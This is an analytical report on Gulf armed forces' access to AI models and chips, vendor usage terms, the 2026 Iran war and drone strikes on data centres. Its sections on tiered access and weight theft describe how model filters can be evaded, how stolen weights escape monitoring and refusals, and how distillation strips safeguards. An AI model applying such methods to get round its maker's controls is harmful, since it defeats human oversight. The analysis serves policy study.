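Google removed a pledge not to pursue weapons from its AI principles in February 2025 (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini model for "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Neither step settles what Google would allow a Gulf customer, but an "all lawful use" clause in a contract with the Emirati government could restrict very little, because that government also makes the law.

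Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now called SpaceXSI, has looser published terms. SpaceXSI (2026) bans hacking, espionage and the development of "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction". It also forbids users to "critically harm" human life, which might cover a missile strike. It has no rule specifically on conventional weapons or military customers, so it would allow military logistics under any interpretation.

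Makers of open models can restrict use only through the licence, and licences differ widely. Meta's Llama licence forbids military use and espionage, though the company has made exceptions for the United States and some allies. The Chinese company DeepSeek barred military use of some early models, then released its R1 model in January 2025 under a standard licence with no such clause. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and many Qwen models also have licences that allow use for any purpose. Even Meta's ban would be hard to enforce, because the company has no user account to close and would probably never learn what ran on a classified network.

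### What OpenAI and xAI have agreed in the Gulf

The published agreements are civilian, but some are broad. At the launch of Stargate UAE, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, promised that it would let "every UAE government agency" connect its data to the most advanced models, according to Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a release on the Emirati president's website. Taken literally, that includes the defence ministry, though Ellison was promoting a product. In November 2026 OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. Stanciuc reported that the sovereign investor Mubadala signed up for investment analysis, and *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (Gnana, 2026) reported that the state oil company joined too. If G42's subsidiary deals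 directly with the ministries, OpenAI may know less about the final user than about its own customers. However, OpenAI's new terms require companies to get approval before passing on direct access to its models.

In Saudi Arabia, Humain and xAI committed in November 2025 to jointly develop more than 500 megawatts of data centres and to deploy Grok in the kingdom (Zawya, *HUMAIN backs xAI with 3bln Series E investment*). Humain then invested $3 billion in xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX, so Humain now holds SpaceX shares (Semafor, *Saudi's HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). Gulf funds are also discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026). There is no evidence that these stakes have made the companies more lenient. Still, a company that suspected military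 misuse would have to consider cutting off a government that buys its services, hosts its data centres and may own some of its shares.

### Where a better model helps

Anthropic's test scores for successive versions of its models suggest which military tasks gain most. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the new model scored 89.6 per cent on CVE Rediscovery, a test of finding known software flaws, compared with 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, so the share of flaws missed fell by about half. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Fable's score rose from 32.4 to 49.1 per cent. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.2 could work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and direct hundreds of subordinate AI agents. A Gulf force with few programmers might be able to use such a model to build mapping software, data links or hacking tools that it would otherwise have to buy abroad.

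The gains are smaller for document work. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office tasks, Fable rose only from 61.5 to 66.1 per cent, and Anthropic's less powerful Opus 5.5 was rated slightly higher than Fable in head-to-head comparisons. An officer who wants 40 reports reduced to a page would hardly see the difference, though the best model might still find a contradiction across thousands of intercepted messages that a weaker one would miss.

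Simpler software can find vehicles in drone video and schedule fuel deliveries, so these tasks barely depend on the leading language models. Drone control might come to depend on them, because the language model Fable improved its score on a simulated robotics test from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent between one version and the next. However, a model of that size is too large to run on the drone itself.

### Tiered access

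Anthropic restricts access to the most dangerous skills by selling the same model under two names. Fable 5.2 is on general sale, with filters that flag requests about hacking, biology and other risky fields. In most applications, the older Opus 4.8 answers the flagged cyber questions and Opus 5 answers the biological ones. Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations, which apply through one programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Access rules have changed quickly. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released the first Fable less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

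For a Gulf armed force, the filters would obstruct hacking but not most staff work. Fable would draft a supply plan for a brigade as readily as for a company, unless Anthropic's monitoring caught the breach of its terms. Vetting also has a weakness in cyber work, because a national agency approved to defend its own networks learns about flaws that it could exploit in other networks.

Filters can also fail, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a way around any developer's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the alleged bypass that led to the June order consisted of asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day.

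### Do Chinese open models make the limits pointless?

Limits on American models are mostly futile for translation, summaries and routine planning, because a Gulf force can download a good Chinese model instead. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the best American models by some months. A force could adapt one to its own documents in hours and run it on chips it already has.

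A few months' difference between models matters more in hacking. Anthropic released the first Mythos 5 in June and version 5.2 in November, so version 5.1 is less than five months older than 5.2, but it missed twice as many flaws. Defenders with the newer model can find and repair those flaws first, leaving fewer for an attacker with the older one. A limit on American models therefore gives defenders extra time, but only if rival makers apply similar limits. Anthropic objected in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could already do what the government feared from Fable.

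Open models also do less to shift the regional balance, because Iran can download the same files. A Gulf state would have more chips to run them on, but it would have an advantage in the models themselves only if it had American ones that Iran can't get.

### Theft of weights

Hosting a model in the Gulf exposes its weights to theft there, a risk that running the service from abroad avoids. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* listed theft of American intellectual property among the risks of the 2025 agreements and noted the scrutiny of G42 over alleged links to Chinese military and intelligence services. There is no publicly known theft of a leading model's weights from a Gulf site.

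Someone who stole a model's weights would escape nearly every control that its maker relies on. Filters such as Fable's work by sending a request to another model, so the thief could run the weights without them. Because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, a stolen copy of the widely sold version should have the hacking skills of the restricted one. The thief could train away most of the remaining refusals, and the maker could not monitor the copy or switch it off.

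The file that holds a model's weights is small enough to steal quickly. Makers don't publish the size of their best models, but two trillion weights at half a byte each would fill one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection could send in about 13 minutes. An operator can slow the transfer by capping outgoing traffic, because the model's text answers need little bandwidth. If 5,000 officers needed 250,000 tokens a second, their answers would take up about one megabyte a second, at roughly four bytes a token. With traffic capped at that rate, the theft would take more than 11 days and use the entire allowance, which would be easy to notice. The cap would not stop an employee from copying the file onto a pocket-sized drive, so the operator also needs encrypted storage and control over who enters the server rooms.

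China would want the model's weights to help it catch up with American makers, and Iran might buy or steal a copy. The host government could also have a motive to obtain them if it feared another shutdown like the one in June. It could copy some of the model's abilities without the weights through distillation, in which a customer puts millions of questions to a model and trains another on the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit this without their permission, and OpenAI warns that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards.

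An AI developer could protect the weights of its most capable models by keeping them in the United States and serving Gulf customers over undersea cables. The added delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter to a staff officer. But the customer would depend on the cables and on a foreign company that the US government can order to cut off service.

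## How are Gulf armed forces tied to civilian AI companies?

There is no publicly known case of US-licensed chips running military work in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia discloses little about defence contracts, however, so the lack of known cases there is weaker evidence that none exist. Public records do show links through which a Gulf force could gain access to a civilian data centre, and this section labels them by type because they vary considerably in strength. "Documented use" means that officials have described their forces using a system. A "signed agreement" is a contract or memorandum, which may never produce anything. "Shared ownership only" means that two bodies have a common owner or leader but no known deal. "Inference" means that the only evidence for a link is that the opportunity exists.

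### Who controls G42, MGX and EDGE

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs the AI company G42 and MGX, an investment company that G42 and the state investor Mubadala founded in 2024. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement also lists him as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of the emirate's AI council. His brother, President Mohamed bin Zayed, is supreme commander of the armed forces. Few people in Abu Dhabi could object if the two men wanted an Emirati military unit to use G42's computers.

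In *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions*, Iskandarani (2026) describes EDGE, an arms group that Abu Dhabi owns and assembled in 2019 from existing defence firms. It has 19,000 employees and sold $5 billion of goods in 2025, 70 per cent of them abroad. Its chairman, Faisal Al Bannai, advises the UAE's president and is also secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the government body that oversees the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). He therefore has a senior role over both the country's main arms maker and the laboratory that built the Falcon language models.

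Staff have also moved between the security sector and civilian AI companies. Al Bannai founded DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company. Peng Xiao, now chief executive of G42, earlier ran DarkMatter's data-analysis subsidiary, Pegasus. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence employees at DarkMatter had hacked phones and computers for the Emirati government. Such careers show that the people running civilian AI know the security services well, but they aren't evidence that anyone has given those services access to processors.

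### Space42's contracts with EDGE

The clearest contractual link between G42 and EDGE is through Space42, a listed Abu Dhabi company that sells satellite communications and analyses satellite images. The company's *Pro forma Financial Information and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 identify G42's holding company as Space42's controlling party. They place an entity called Fount Trust above that holding company, but the trust's name does not indicate who benefits from it.

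In February 2025, Space42 made two deals with FADA, an EDGE company set up to analyse satellite images for the state. One was a contract worth 378 million dirhams (about $103 million) for an image-analysis platform that the two companies would develop over several years with "multiple government end-users" (Ranjan, 2025). The other was a plan for a joint venture that would own and operate "dual-use" observation satellites and serve defence as well as city planners and environmental agencies, according to Via Satellite's *Space42 Forms JV to Boost EO Capabilities* (2025). Space42's *Annual Report 2025* records a memorandum with FADA in February and an alliance with EDGE on satellite communications in November. The alliance covers both defence and civilian customers (RF Globalnet, 2025).

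By November 2025, Space42 had launched five observation satellites of its own, which use radar to take images at night and through cloud. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi news outlet, described one of them at IDEX as "poised to assist the Ministry of Defence". This is a prediction by a company with a commercial interest, but it includes the customer's name, which the contracts omit.

Space42's accounts give less detail. Government bodies supplied $434 million of its $577 million revenue in 2025, and a single unnamed customer supplied $343 million. Its largest contract, worth $5.1 billion over 17 years for capacity on two communications satellites, is with "a government entity". Space42 also does some AI and mapping work for UAE government bodies after it has been awarded the work but before the two sides have settled a detailed agreement, so a search for signed military contracts could miss work that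 is well under way. The division responsible had $284 million in unbilled work on its books at the end of 2025.

GIQ, Space42's software for analysing satellite images, may link military customers to American chips unusually closely. Space42 sells it through Microsoft's Azure marketplace, and Zawya reported in 2026 that the company had added applications for defence and security. An Emirati intelligence officer could perhaps open a GIQ account on Azure and use Microsoft's licensed GPUs in the UAE to search radar images for missile launchers, though Microsoft could close the account. This is an inference, because a marketplace listing doesn't show who buys the software or which processors run it.

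### Government cloud contracts

Abu Dhabi's government has a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company, for a "sovereign" cloud to run public services. Sheikh Tahnoon attended the signing. The emirate's departments are civilian, and the defence ministry belongs to the federal government, so this contract alone does not give the armed forces use of Core42's computers.

In May 2026 Core42 (2026) announced a later, broader deal, a partnership with Solutions+, a technology services company, to supply cloud and AI infrastructure to Mubadala's companies and Abu Dhabi government bodies. Channel Post MEA's *Core42 and Solutions+ Partner to Build Sovereign AI Infrastructure Across Mubadala Group* says the deal also covers government entities "across Abu Dhabi and the UAE", and that customers would get GPU time and access to language models. Read literally, "government entities"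 could include the defence ministry. Such an arrangement would be convenient for an armed force, which could buy computing through the same supplier as the health department without ever appearing in an export licence application.

Core42 and TII have signed an agreement on digital sovereignty and cybersecurity, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Core42 and TII partner to boost UAE digital sovereignty*. TII develops defence software, so it would be a natural customer for Core42's GPUs, but a cybersecurity agreement is not evidence that Core42 supplies it with computing for military work.

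### The Emirati defence ministry's AI programme

The UAE defence ministry announced its own AI programme in spring 2026. According to The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE defence ministry taps AI to sharpen military planning and operations*, the programme aims to improve planning and data analysis, manage resources more efficiently and build new digital infrastructure. A few hundred chips could handle these staff tasks. The announcement includes no budget or hardware details. The ministry is working with "strategic partners", but the magazine doesn't name them, and anyone trying to trace the licensed chips would want those names first.

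Officials have been more specific about systems already in service. At a defence conference in Abu Dhabi in January 2026, Major General Mubarak Saeed Al Jabri, the ministry's senior official for AI, said that locally made vehicles or craft with autonomous systems were carrying counter-drone equipment, and that the navy was using unmanned surveillance craft along the coast. *Highlighting Autonomy and Global Security Transformation*, an account of the event in the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi, also shows how small the group of companies and officials in this field is. A Space42 executive chaired a panel that included EDGE's head of platforms, and TII's chief executive sat on another with the ministry's director of capability development.

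Al Jabri's remarks count as documented military use of autonomy because he is an official describing his own forces. They are poor evidence about data centres, since such craft can run on small onboard computers and he did not say where the software was trained.

defenseAI, a newer Emirati company, claims to be closer to command decisions. It announced itself in November 2026 after three years of working in secret, with more than 100 engineers and four products. These cover battle management, battlefield analysis, planning and readiness checks. Technical Review Middle East's *UAE sovereign military AI expands as defenseAI launches C5I suite* reported that the first systems were already in the field, but did not identify the customer or the company's owners. The most obvious customer is the UAE's armed forces, but that is a guess.

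### Talon Synapse

Emirati forces may also get AI tools directly from the US military. On 28 July 2026, US Central Command (CENTCOM) announced Task Force Talon Synapse, a joint unit with the UAE in which about 20 Americans and Emiratis would work in Abu Dhabi. The unit would work on intelligence support, protection of critical infrastructure and regional monitoring (CENTCOM, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, had discussed the idea with Sheikh Tahnoon the year before, and CENTCOM met AI industry leaders and Emirati defence officials in the region in June.

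An American commander planning military AI with the UAE dealt with Tahnoon, which made sense because he is the national security adviser. But Tahnoon also chairs G42, the country's largest buyer of AI chips, so the person best placed to connect the task force with G42's data centres was involved from the start.

The task force was still mostly a plan in July. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military forms first bilateral AI task force with United Arab Emirates* (2026) reported that the two sides had yet to sign the memorandum of understanding, and that the task force would supply AI tools directly to military users. Neither government appears to have announced a formal launch since. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the announcement was "unusually broad" and might be meant mainly as a signal. The official also asked what the UAE would get in return for its data, how secret the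 work would be and which networks would carry it. The choice of network matters most here, because the work would not need a Gulf data centre if it stayed on American military networks.

### What EDGE and TII's companies make

EDGE builds drones, missiles, armoured vehicles and naval vessels. Khaled Al Zaabi, who runs its platforms business, told the January conference that AI was meant to let small teams control large fleets of different machines. The war with Iran brought the group customers and helped it promote its products. Al Bannai credited locally made jammers with 85 per cent of the UAE's drone interceptions, but a defence researcher told Iskandarani that the figure was hard to verify. Jammers work by drowning out radio signals, which does not require an advanced AI chip such as the GB300.

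TII has meanwhile turned some of its research into companies. Technology Innovation Institute's *From Deep Science to Defence Deployment* (2026) introduced three of them at Eurosatory, the Paris arms fair, in June:

- TACTICAAI combines satellite images, maps, video, sensor readings and public information in one picture. It is meant to help a commander define a mission and decide what to do next.
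- SIRBAI plans missions for groups of autonomous machines, including swarms, and coordinates them so that an operator can supervise the whole group instead of steering each one.
- CENTAURE.AI connects existing cameras and sensors, looks for threats and manages the response to an incident.

TII promises that in all three "the human decides", but it also says CENTAURE.AI can either recommend a response or carry one out. The institute did not name a military customer or specify any hardware. TACTICAAI would gain most from a big data centre because it has to draw on many kinds of data at once, while SIRBAI's swarms would need much of their software on board.

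TII, the state's AI laboratory, presents the three companies as part of a pipeline that supports EDGE, the state's arms maker. At least one of them has a formal arrangement with EDGE. According to Zawya, EDGE, TII and two robotics firms, Micropolis and SteerAI, signed an agreement in January 2026 to build driverless ground vehicles for logistics, with TACTICAAI supplying the overall picture. The agreement leaves open whether the army will buy the vehicles and whose computers would run TACTICAAI.

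EDGE's foreign partnerships mostly concern weapons and the chips inside them. In November 2025, EDGE and the American drone maker Anduril announced a joint venture to build autonomous aircraft in the UAE. In February 2026, EDGE agreed to explore a joint venture in remotely operated weapons with Spain's EM&E Group, with possible sales of about $1.5 billion (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *EDGE and EM&E Explore the Establishment of a Joint Defense Venture*, 2026). In June, it signed a pact with France's Safran on precision-guided weapons (Essaid, *Edge and Safran sign pact to develop next-generation smart weapons*, 2026). Lockheed Martin has agreed to help the UAE design and assemble chiplets, small pieces of silicon that are joined into one processor. EDGE's missile company, Halcon, is to put such processors into targeting and guidance systems.

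The chiplet project could matter more to Emirati weapons than another thousand GB300s, because it would supply Halcon with processors designed for use in missiles. Limits on data centres would not cover the project. US export law determines whether EDGE itself may use the licensed chips.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Humain has a closer formal tie to its country's arms industry than G42 does. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns both Humain and Saudi Arabian Military Industries (SAMI), the state company that makes and maintains weapons and military electronics. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both the fund and Humain. His brother, Prince Khalid bin Salman, is defence minister. Common ownership would make a contract between Humain and SAMI easy to arrange, but it does not show that they have one.

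A second route is through the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency founded in 2019 that answers to the prime minister. It runs a government cloud called Deem and developed ALLaM before Humain took the model over. SDAIA also absorbed the National Information Center, formerly part of the interior ministry, so it has experience handling police and identity records. Humain's first Blackwell chips were reportedly put to use for government services in late 2025. If the defence ministry became a customer of the same services, it could use the chips without a separate military purchase. This is an inference, and the reports of government use did not identify the defence ministry as a user.

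Qatar keeps its military and its civilian AI company further apart. Its sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company, Qai, while the defence ministry has its own company, Barzan Holdings, to develop and buy military technology. Both belong to the state, so Qatar's leaders could order them to work together. No chip delivery has been confirmed, which for now is a more practical limit on military use than the separation between the companies.

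### How strong is each link?

The grades in the table apply only to the link in the first column, not to military use of US-licensed chips. Grading that use would require the missing evidence listed in the last column.

| Link | Grade | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati forces and autonomous patrol and counter-drone systems | Documented use | Where the software was trained, and on what chips |
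| G42's Space42 and EDGE's FADA | Signed agreement | Names of the government users; the computers that process the images |
| TII and EDGE, through TACTICAAI | Signed agreement | A military buyer and a place where the software runs |
| Core42 and Abu Dhabi's government | Signed agreement, for civilian services | Any defence user |
| US and Emirati forces in Talon Synapse | Announced in July 2026; signature unconfirmed | A launch, and the network that carries the work |
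| defenseAI and the Emirati forces | Inference | The customer's name |
| MGX and EDGE | Inference, from ties within Abu Dhabi's leadership | Any contract |
| Humain and SAMI | Shared ownership only | A contract or a shared system |
| SDAIA or Humain and the Saudi defence ministry | Inference | The ministry's name on a list of users |
| Qai and Qatar's armed forces | Inference | Delivered chips, then a military user |

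## Does AI infrastructure strengthen the Gulf states against Iran or make them targets?

Links between Gulf forces and AI companies matter militarily only if they change what happens in a war. On the evidence so far, large data centres have done more to expose the UAE to attack than to defend it. During the 2026 war, Iran fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the UAE in under six weeks. Emirati and allied defences stopped most of them, using equipment that does not depend on a large data centre. On the second day, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE.

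### What a military balance measures

A military balance is the relative ability of states to achieve their aims by force or stop others from achieving theirs, so it depends on what each side wants. Iran wanted the war to hurt enough countries that some would press Washington to stop fighting. The UAE wanted to protect its residents and keep its ports, airports and oil exports working. A state with those aims can shoot down nearly everything fired at it and still fall short of them if tankers stop sailing.

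Chip counts don't measure military strength, because data, networks, trained staff and weapons also limit what a force can do. An air-defence battery with 30 interceptors can stop at most 30 missiles, however many chips support it. And if a Gulf state's advantage depends on one building, Iran can cancel it with a drone that can reach the building, even without chips of its own.

### The war since February

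On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired at Israel, American bases and civilian targets in the Gulf states, and attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz until most commercial traffic stopped. War on the Rocks' *What's Going On In Iran?* (2026), a running chronology from an American defence outlet, describes the Gulf strikes as an attempt to extend the harm to countries that might restrain Washington. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain struck back. On 7 April (8 April in the Gulf) the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire, which President Trump later extended. The US Navy began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April.

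Fighting flared again in early June. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum meant to lift the blockade, reopen the strait and start 60 days of talks. But ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) notes that the memorandum required only Iran's "best efforts" on safe passage. Within three weeks Iran was attacking ships that avoided its preferred route, and American aircraft were bombing Iran. Trump declared the ceasefire over on 8 July, according to ABC News and Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), though War on the Rocks gives 10 July.

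The blockade then resumed, and in August the United States turned from air strikes to economic pressure. On 18 August the UAE accused Iran of firing two ballistic missiles at shipping. Both fell into the sea, Pavithran reported in *UAE Defence Ministry*. The UAE halted all trade and financial transactions with Iran the same day, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 19, 2026* (2026). American and Iranian forces exchanged limited fire again from September, while Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen fought Saudi Arabia.

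By early December mediators were trying to break this stalemate with an interim deal. According to Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026), Qatar has given both sides a draft under which Washington would lift the blockade and release some frozen Iranian money. Iran would admit inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites and then reopen the strait under an arrangement with Oman that Washington opposes. The UAE has its own channel to Ahmad Vahidi, commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. Vice President Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials on 3 December, but Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that no direct talks were planned, mainly because Iran insisted on preconditions.

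### What the UAE shot down

The UAE defence ministry counted 537 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,256 drones by 8 April. Shephard Media's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026) says Emirati forces "engaged" these weapons, a broader category than those destroyed. The attacks killed ten civilians, two members of the armed forces and a Moroccan contractor working for the military, according to The National's *More than 85% of Iran's drone strikes on UAE thwarted by Edge*. By 4 May the totals had risen by only 12 ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and four drones.

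More detailed figures exist for the opening of the war. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, collected the ministry's announcements for the defence publisher Janes:

| Ministry's report | Ballistic missiles | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 132 intercepted, 5 fell into the sea | 195 intercepted, 14 not |
| 1 March | 20 intercepted, 8 fell into the sea | 311 intercepted, 21 hit civilian targets |
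| Both days | 152 of 165 intercepted (92%) | 506 of 541 intercepted (94%) |

These figures come from a combatant's defence ministry, which has a strong incentive in wartime to overstate the success of its air defences. The ministry did, however, report that the 21 drones killed three foreign workers and injured 58 people, and that two more drones hit a naval base in Abu Dhabi. The missiles that fell into the sea may not have been failed interceptions, because crews often save interceptors by ignoring missiles that will land harmlessly.

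About 6 per cent of the drones got past the defences in those two days. If that rate had held until 8 April, roughly 146 drones would have got through, some of which would have come down in the sea or desert. If each drone has an independent 6.5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 35 at one building has about a 90 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. The ministry counted 35 drones on 8 April alone. Defences around an important site would probably do better than the national average, but the extra batteries would have to come from somewhere else.

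### EDGE's claim to have stopped 85 per cent of the drones

The figure of 85 per cent comes from EDGE and its leaders, who have given incompatible versions of it. The National reported in May that EDGE's systems had eliminated more than 85 per cent of the drones launched at the UAE. Khaleej Times' *UAE-made jammers stopped 85% of Iranian drones amid nearly 3,000 attacks* (2026) credits jammers made in the UAE, with EDGE's equipment as the backbone. EDGE's chief executive, Hamad Al Marar, was more careful in an interview for Breaking Defense's *EDGE CEO talks company's role in Iran conflict, plus future partnerships* (2026), attributing 80 to 85 per cent of *interceptions* to local systems that were "not necessarily EDGE".

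Eighty-five per cent of 2,256 drones is about 1,920, whereas 80 per cent of interceptions is about 1,690 if the interception rate of the first two days held, and an unknown number of those should be credited to other Emirati suppliers. EDGE also has a commercial interest in the larger number. Al Marar told The National that he expected the war to raise demand for its products.

Jamming makes any such count uncertain. Al Marar named two systems, SKYSHIELD and NAVCONTROL, that interfere with satellite navigation. Satellite signals are so weak at the ground that a modest transmitter can drown them out. A spoofer instead sends false signals that make a drone miscalculate its position. A drone that loses the signal falls back on its motion sensors, whose errors grow as it flies. It may then miss its target by kilometres and crash without anyone having seen the jammer take effect. Investigators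 who find the wreck would have to work out whether jamming, a mechanical fault or bad programming brought it down.

Even so, the claim could be true. Cheap long-range drones often depend on satellite navigation, and a jammer can affect many of them at once without using up a missile, so a share well above half is believable. An outsider would need flight tracks and wreckage reports to tell whether it was 60 or 85 per cent.

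### Software updates overnight

Chaouki Kasmi, EDGE's technology chief, gave Khaleej Times the most detailed account of AI in the UAE's defence. He said Iran kept changing its drones' airframes and sensors and adding countermeasures. A request for a fix would arrive at 4 pm, one team would work through the night, and another would install the update before 10 am, in time for the next shift. EDGE had spent years collecting real and artificial data from radar, cameras and radio receivers. During the war, its engineers cleaned and labelled the data from each interception, retrained the AI models and put them back into the systems that had just been used.

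That is a credible and valuable use of AI, because a force that can alter its own jammers doesn't have to wait for a foreign manufacturer when the enemy changes frequencies. But Kasmi gave no figures for performance before and after an update, and the early results limit how much the updates can explain. The defenders stopped 93 per cent of the drones on the first day, before they had any wartime data to learn from, and nearly a quarter of all the drones came in the first two days. Later updates may have kept the interception rate from falling as Iran adapted, but showing that would require daily results for each type of drone.

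Retraining of this kind needs very little computing. Suppose engineers train a detection model by going through a million labelled images 50 times, at 600 billion operations per image each time. That takes 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one GB300 would finish in a little over eight hours at the rate assumed earlier, 10¹⁵ operations a second. Small models often leave most of a large chip idle, so a cautious estimate might assume a tenth of that speed. EDGE could then run eight chips in a server room and finish in about ten hours, which still fits between 4 pm and 10 am.

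The timing also makes it unlikely that G42's new chips helped, because news of the first delivery came a month after the main attacks ended. Microsoft already had thousands of GPUs in the country. Kasmi said that EDGE's staff were using AI to develop hardware and software faster, but he did not identify the models or the computers. A coding assistant running in a commercial data centre could have contributed to that work.

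### Jammers, interceptors, AI and allies

EDGE's percentage covers only drones. The 537 ballistic missiles required different defenses, because they descend at several times the speed of sound and navigation jamming does little to stop them. Against ballistic missiles, the UAE relies mainly on imported interceptors, including the American Patriot and THAAD systems.

| Means of defence | Used mainly against | Evidence of its effect | Computing |
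|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor missiles | Ballistic and cruise missiles | Ministry's figure of 152 ballistic missiles intercepted in two days | Radar and fire-control computers with the battery |
| Jammers and spoofers | Drones | EDGE's 80 to 85 per cent; no independent count | Built into the equipment |
| AI models | Detecting and identifying drones | Kasmi's account, without before-and-after figures | Small processors in the field; a few larger chips for retraining |
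| Allied forces | All three types of weapon | Al Marar's description of a "multinational" defence; the ministry's totals do not separate their share | Their own military networks |

Interceptors are expensive and slow to make. If crews fired two at each of the 537 ballistic missiles, a common practice, they used roughly 1,000 interceptors. More AI chips cannot replace them. Better software might save some shots by predicting sooner where a missile will land, but air-defence computers made such predictions long before the AI boom.

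Allies probably mattered a great deal. American forces were fighting Iran from bases across the region, and Israel deployed air defences to the UAE. American and Israeli strikes on launchers and stockpiles may also have reduced the number of weapons that Iran could fire, and the Americans used AI in choosing their targets. Of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at the UAE during the 40-day campaign, 31 per cent came in the first two days. That fits this explanation, but it would also fit a decision by Iran to save missiles for later.

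Large data centres therefore had no demonstrated part in the defence, though they could have one in a future war. Al Marar told Breaking Defense that AI mission-planning tools were starting to propose better equipment placements than planners had thought of. A force could simulate thousands of raids overnight to decide where to put its jammers, and a big data centre would let it run more simulations. But the jammers would still have to be in the right places on the first morning, and the UAE placed its own correctly in February without G42's new chips.

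Good interception did not settle the contest with Iran, which closed the strait with drones, missiles, mines and small armed boats. War on the Rocks reported in late October that commercial traffic remained far below its pre-war level. The United States, with far more AI and firepower than any Gulf state, had not reopened the strait. More computing could help the UAE spot a minelayer at night or tell a missile boat from a fishing boat, but shipowners would still want to know that nobody would shoot at their tankers. Iran's ability to deny the Gulf states normal trade is the part of the balance that shifted most in its favour during the war, and AI has not visibly reduced it.

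### Strikes on Amazon's data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones, which fly to a set location and explode, hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. Amazon said a drone landing nearby caused the damage in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), while RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes it to debris from a nearby strike. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power to equipment. Cloud companies keep copies of data at several sites to guard against failures, but the copies offer less protection when drones hit two sites in one morning.

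Customers of banks, payment services, ride-hailing apps and food-delivery firms lost service. Small Wars Journal (2026) put the disruption to these services at more than 24 hours. The data centers were out of service for much longer. Just Security reported in July that AWS servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and that Iranian missiles had hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again after the ceasefire collapsed.

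Iranian state media said that Iran targeted the site in the first Bahrain strike because Amazon supported the American armed forces, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). The US military does use Amazon's cloud. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on it, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work. That work may not have run in the Gulf, because Amazon has data centres on several continents.

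Iran later threatened companies other than Amazon. On 31 March Iranian state media listed American companies that Iran would target, including Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Palantir and Nvidia, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* (2026). NDTV also noted reports that American or Israeli forces had hit a data centre in Tehran that month. On 3 April an IRGC general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published a video with satellite images of the Stargate UAE campus. Small Wars Journal reports that he said Iran would strike if Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination works. The ceasefire came four days after the video.

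Emirati AI has since become a grievance in its own right for Iranian media. After the United States loosened its export rules in July, *US 'rewards' UAE with expanded AI access after role in war* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, presented the change as the UAE's reward for siding with Trump. Just Security, from a very different standpoint, also thought officials probably meant it partly as a reward.

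### What the war costs the builders

Gulf governments attracted technology companies with land and cheap energy, Jones (2026) noted in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* two days after the strikes. The UAE was also slightly faster. Before the war, a 100-megawatt site took an average of 22 months there, compared with two years in the United States. Just Security's analysts assumed that the war would delay projects by six months, raise construction costs, excluding computing equipment, by 10 per cent, and add a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of the capital invested. Under those assumptions, which they consider fairly conservative, building in the UAE becomes less profitable than building in the United States.

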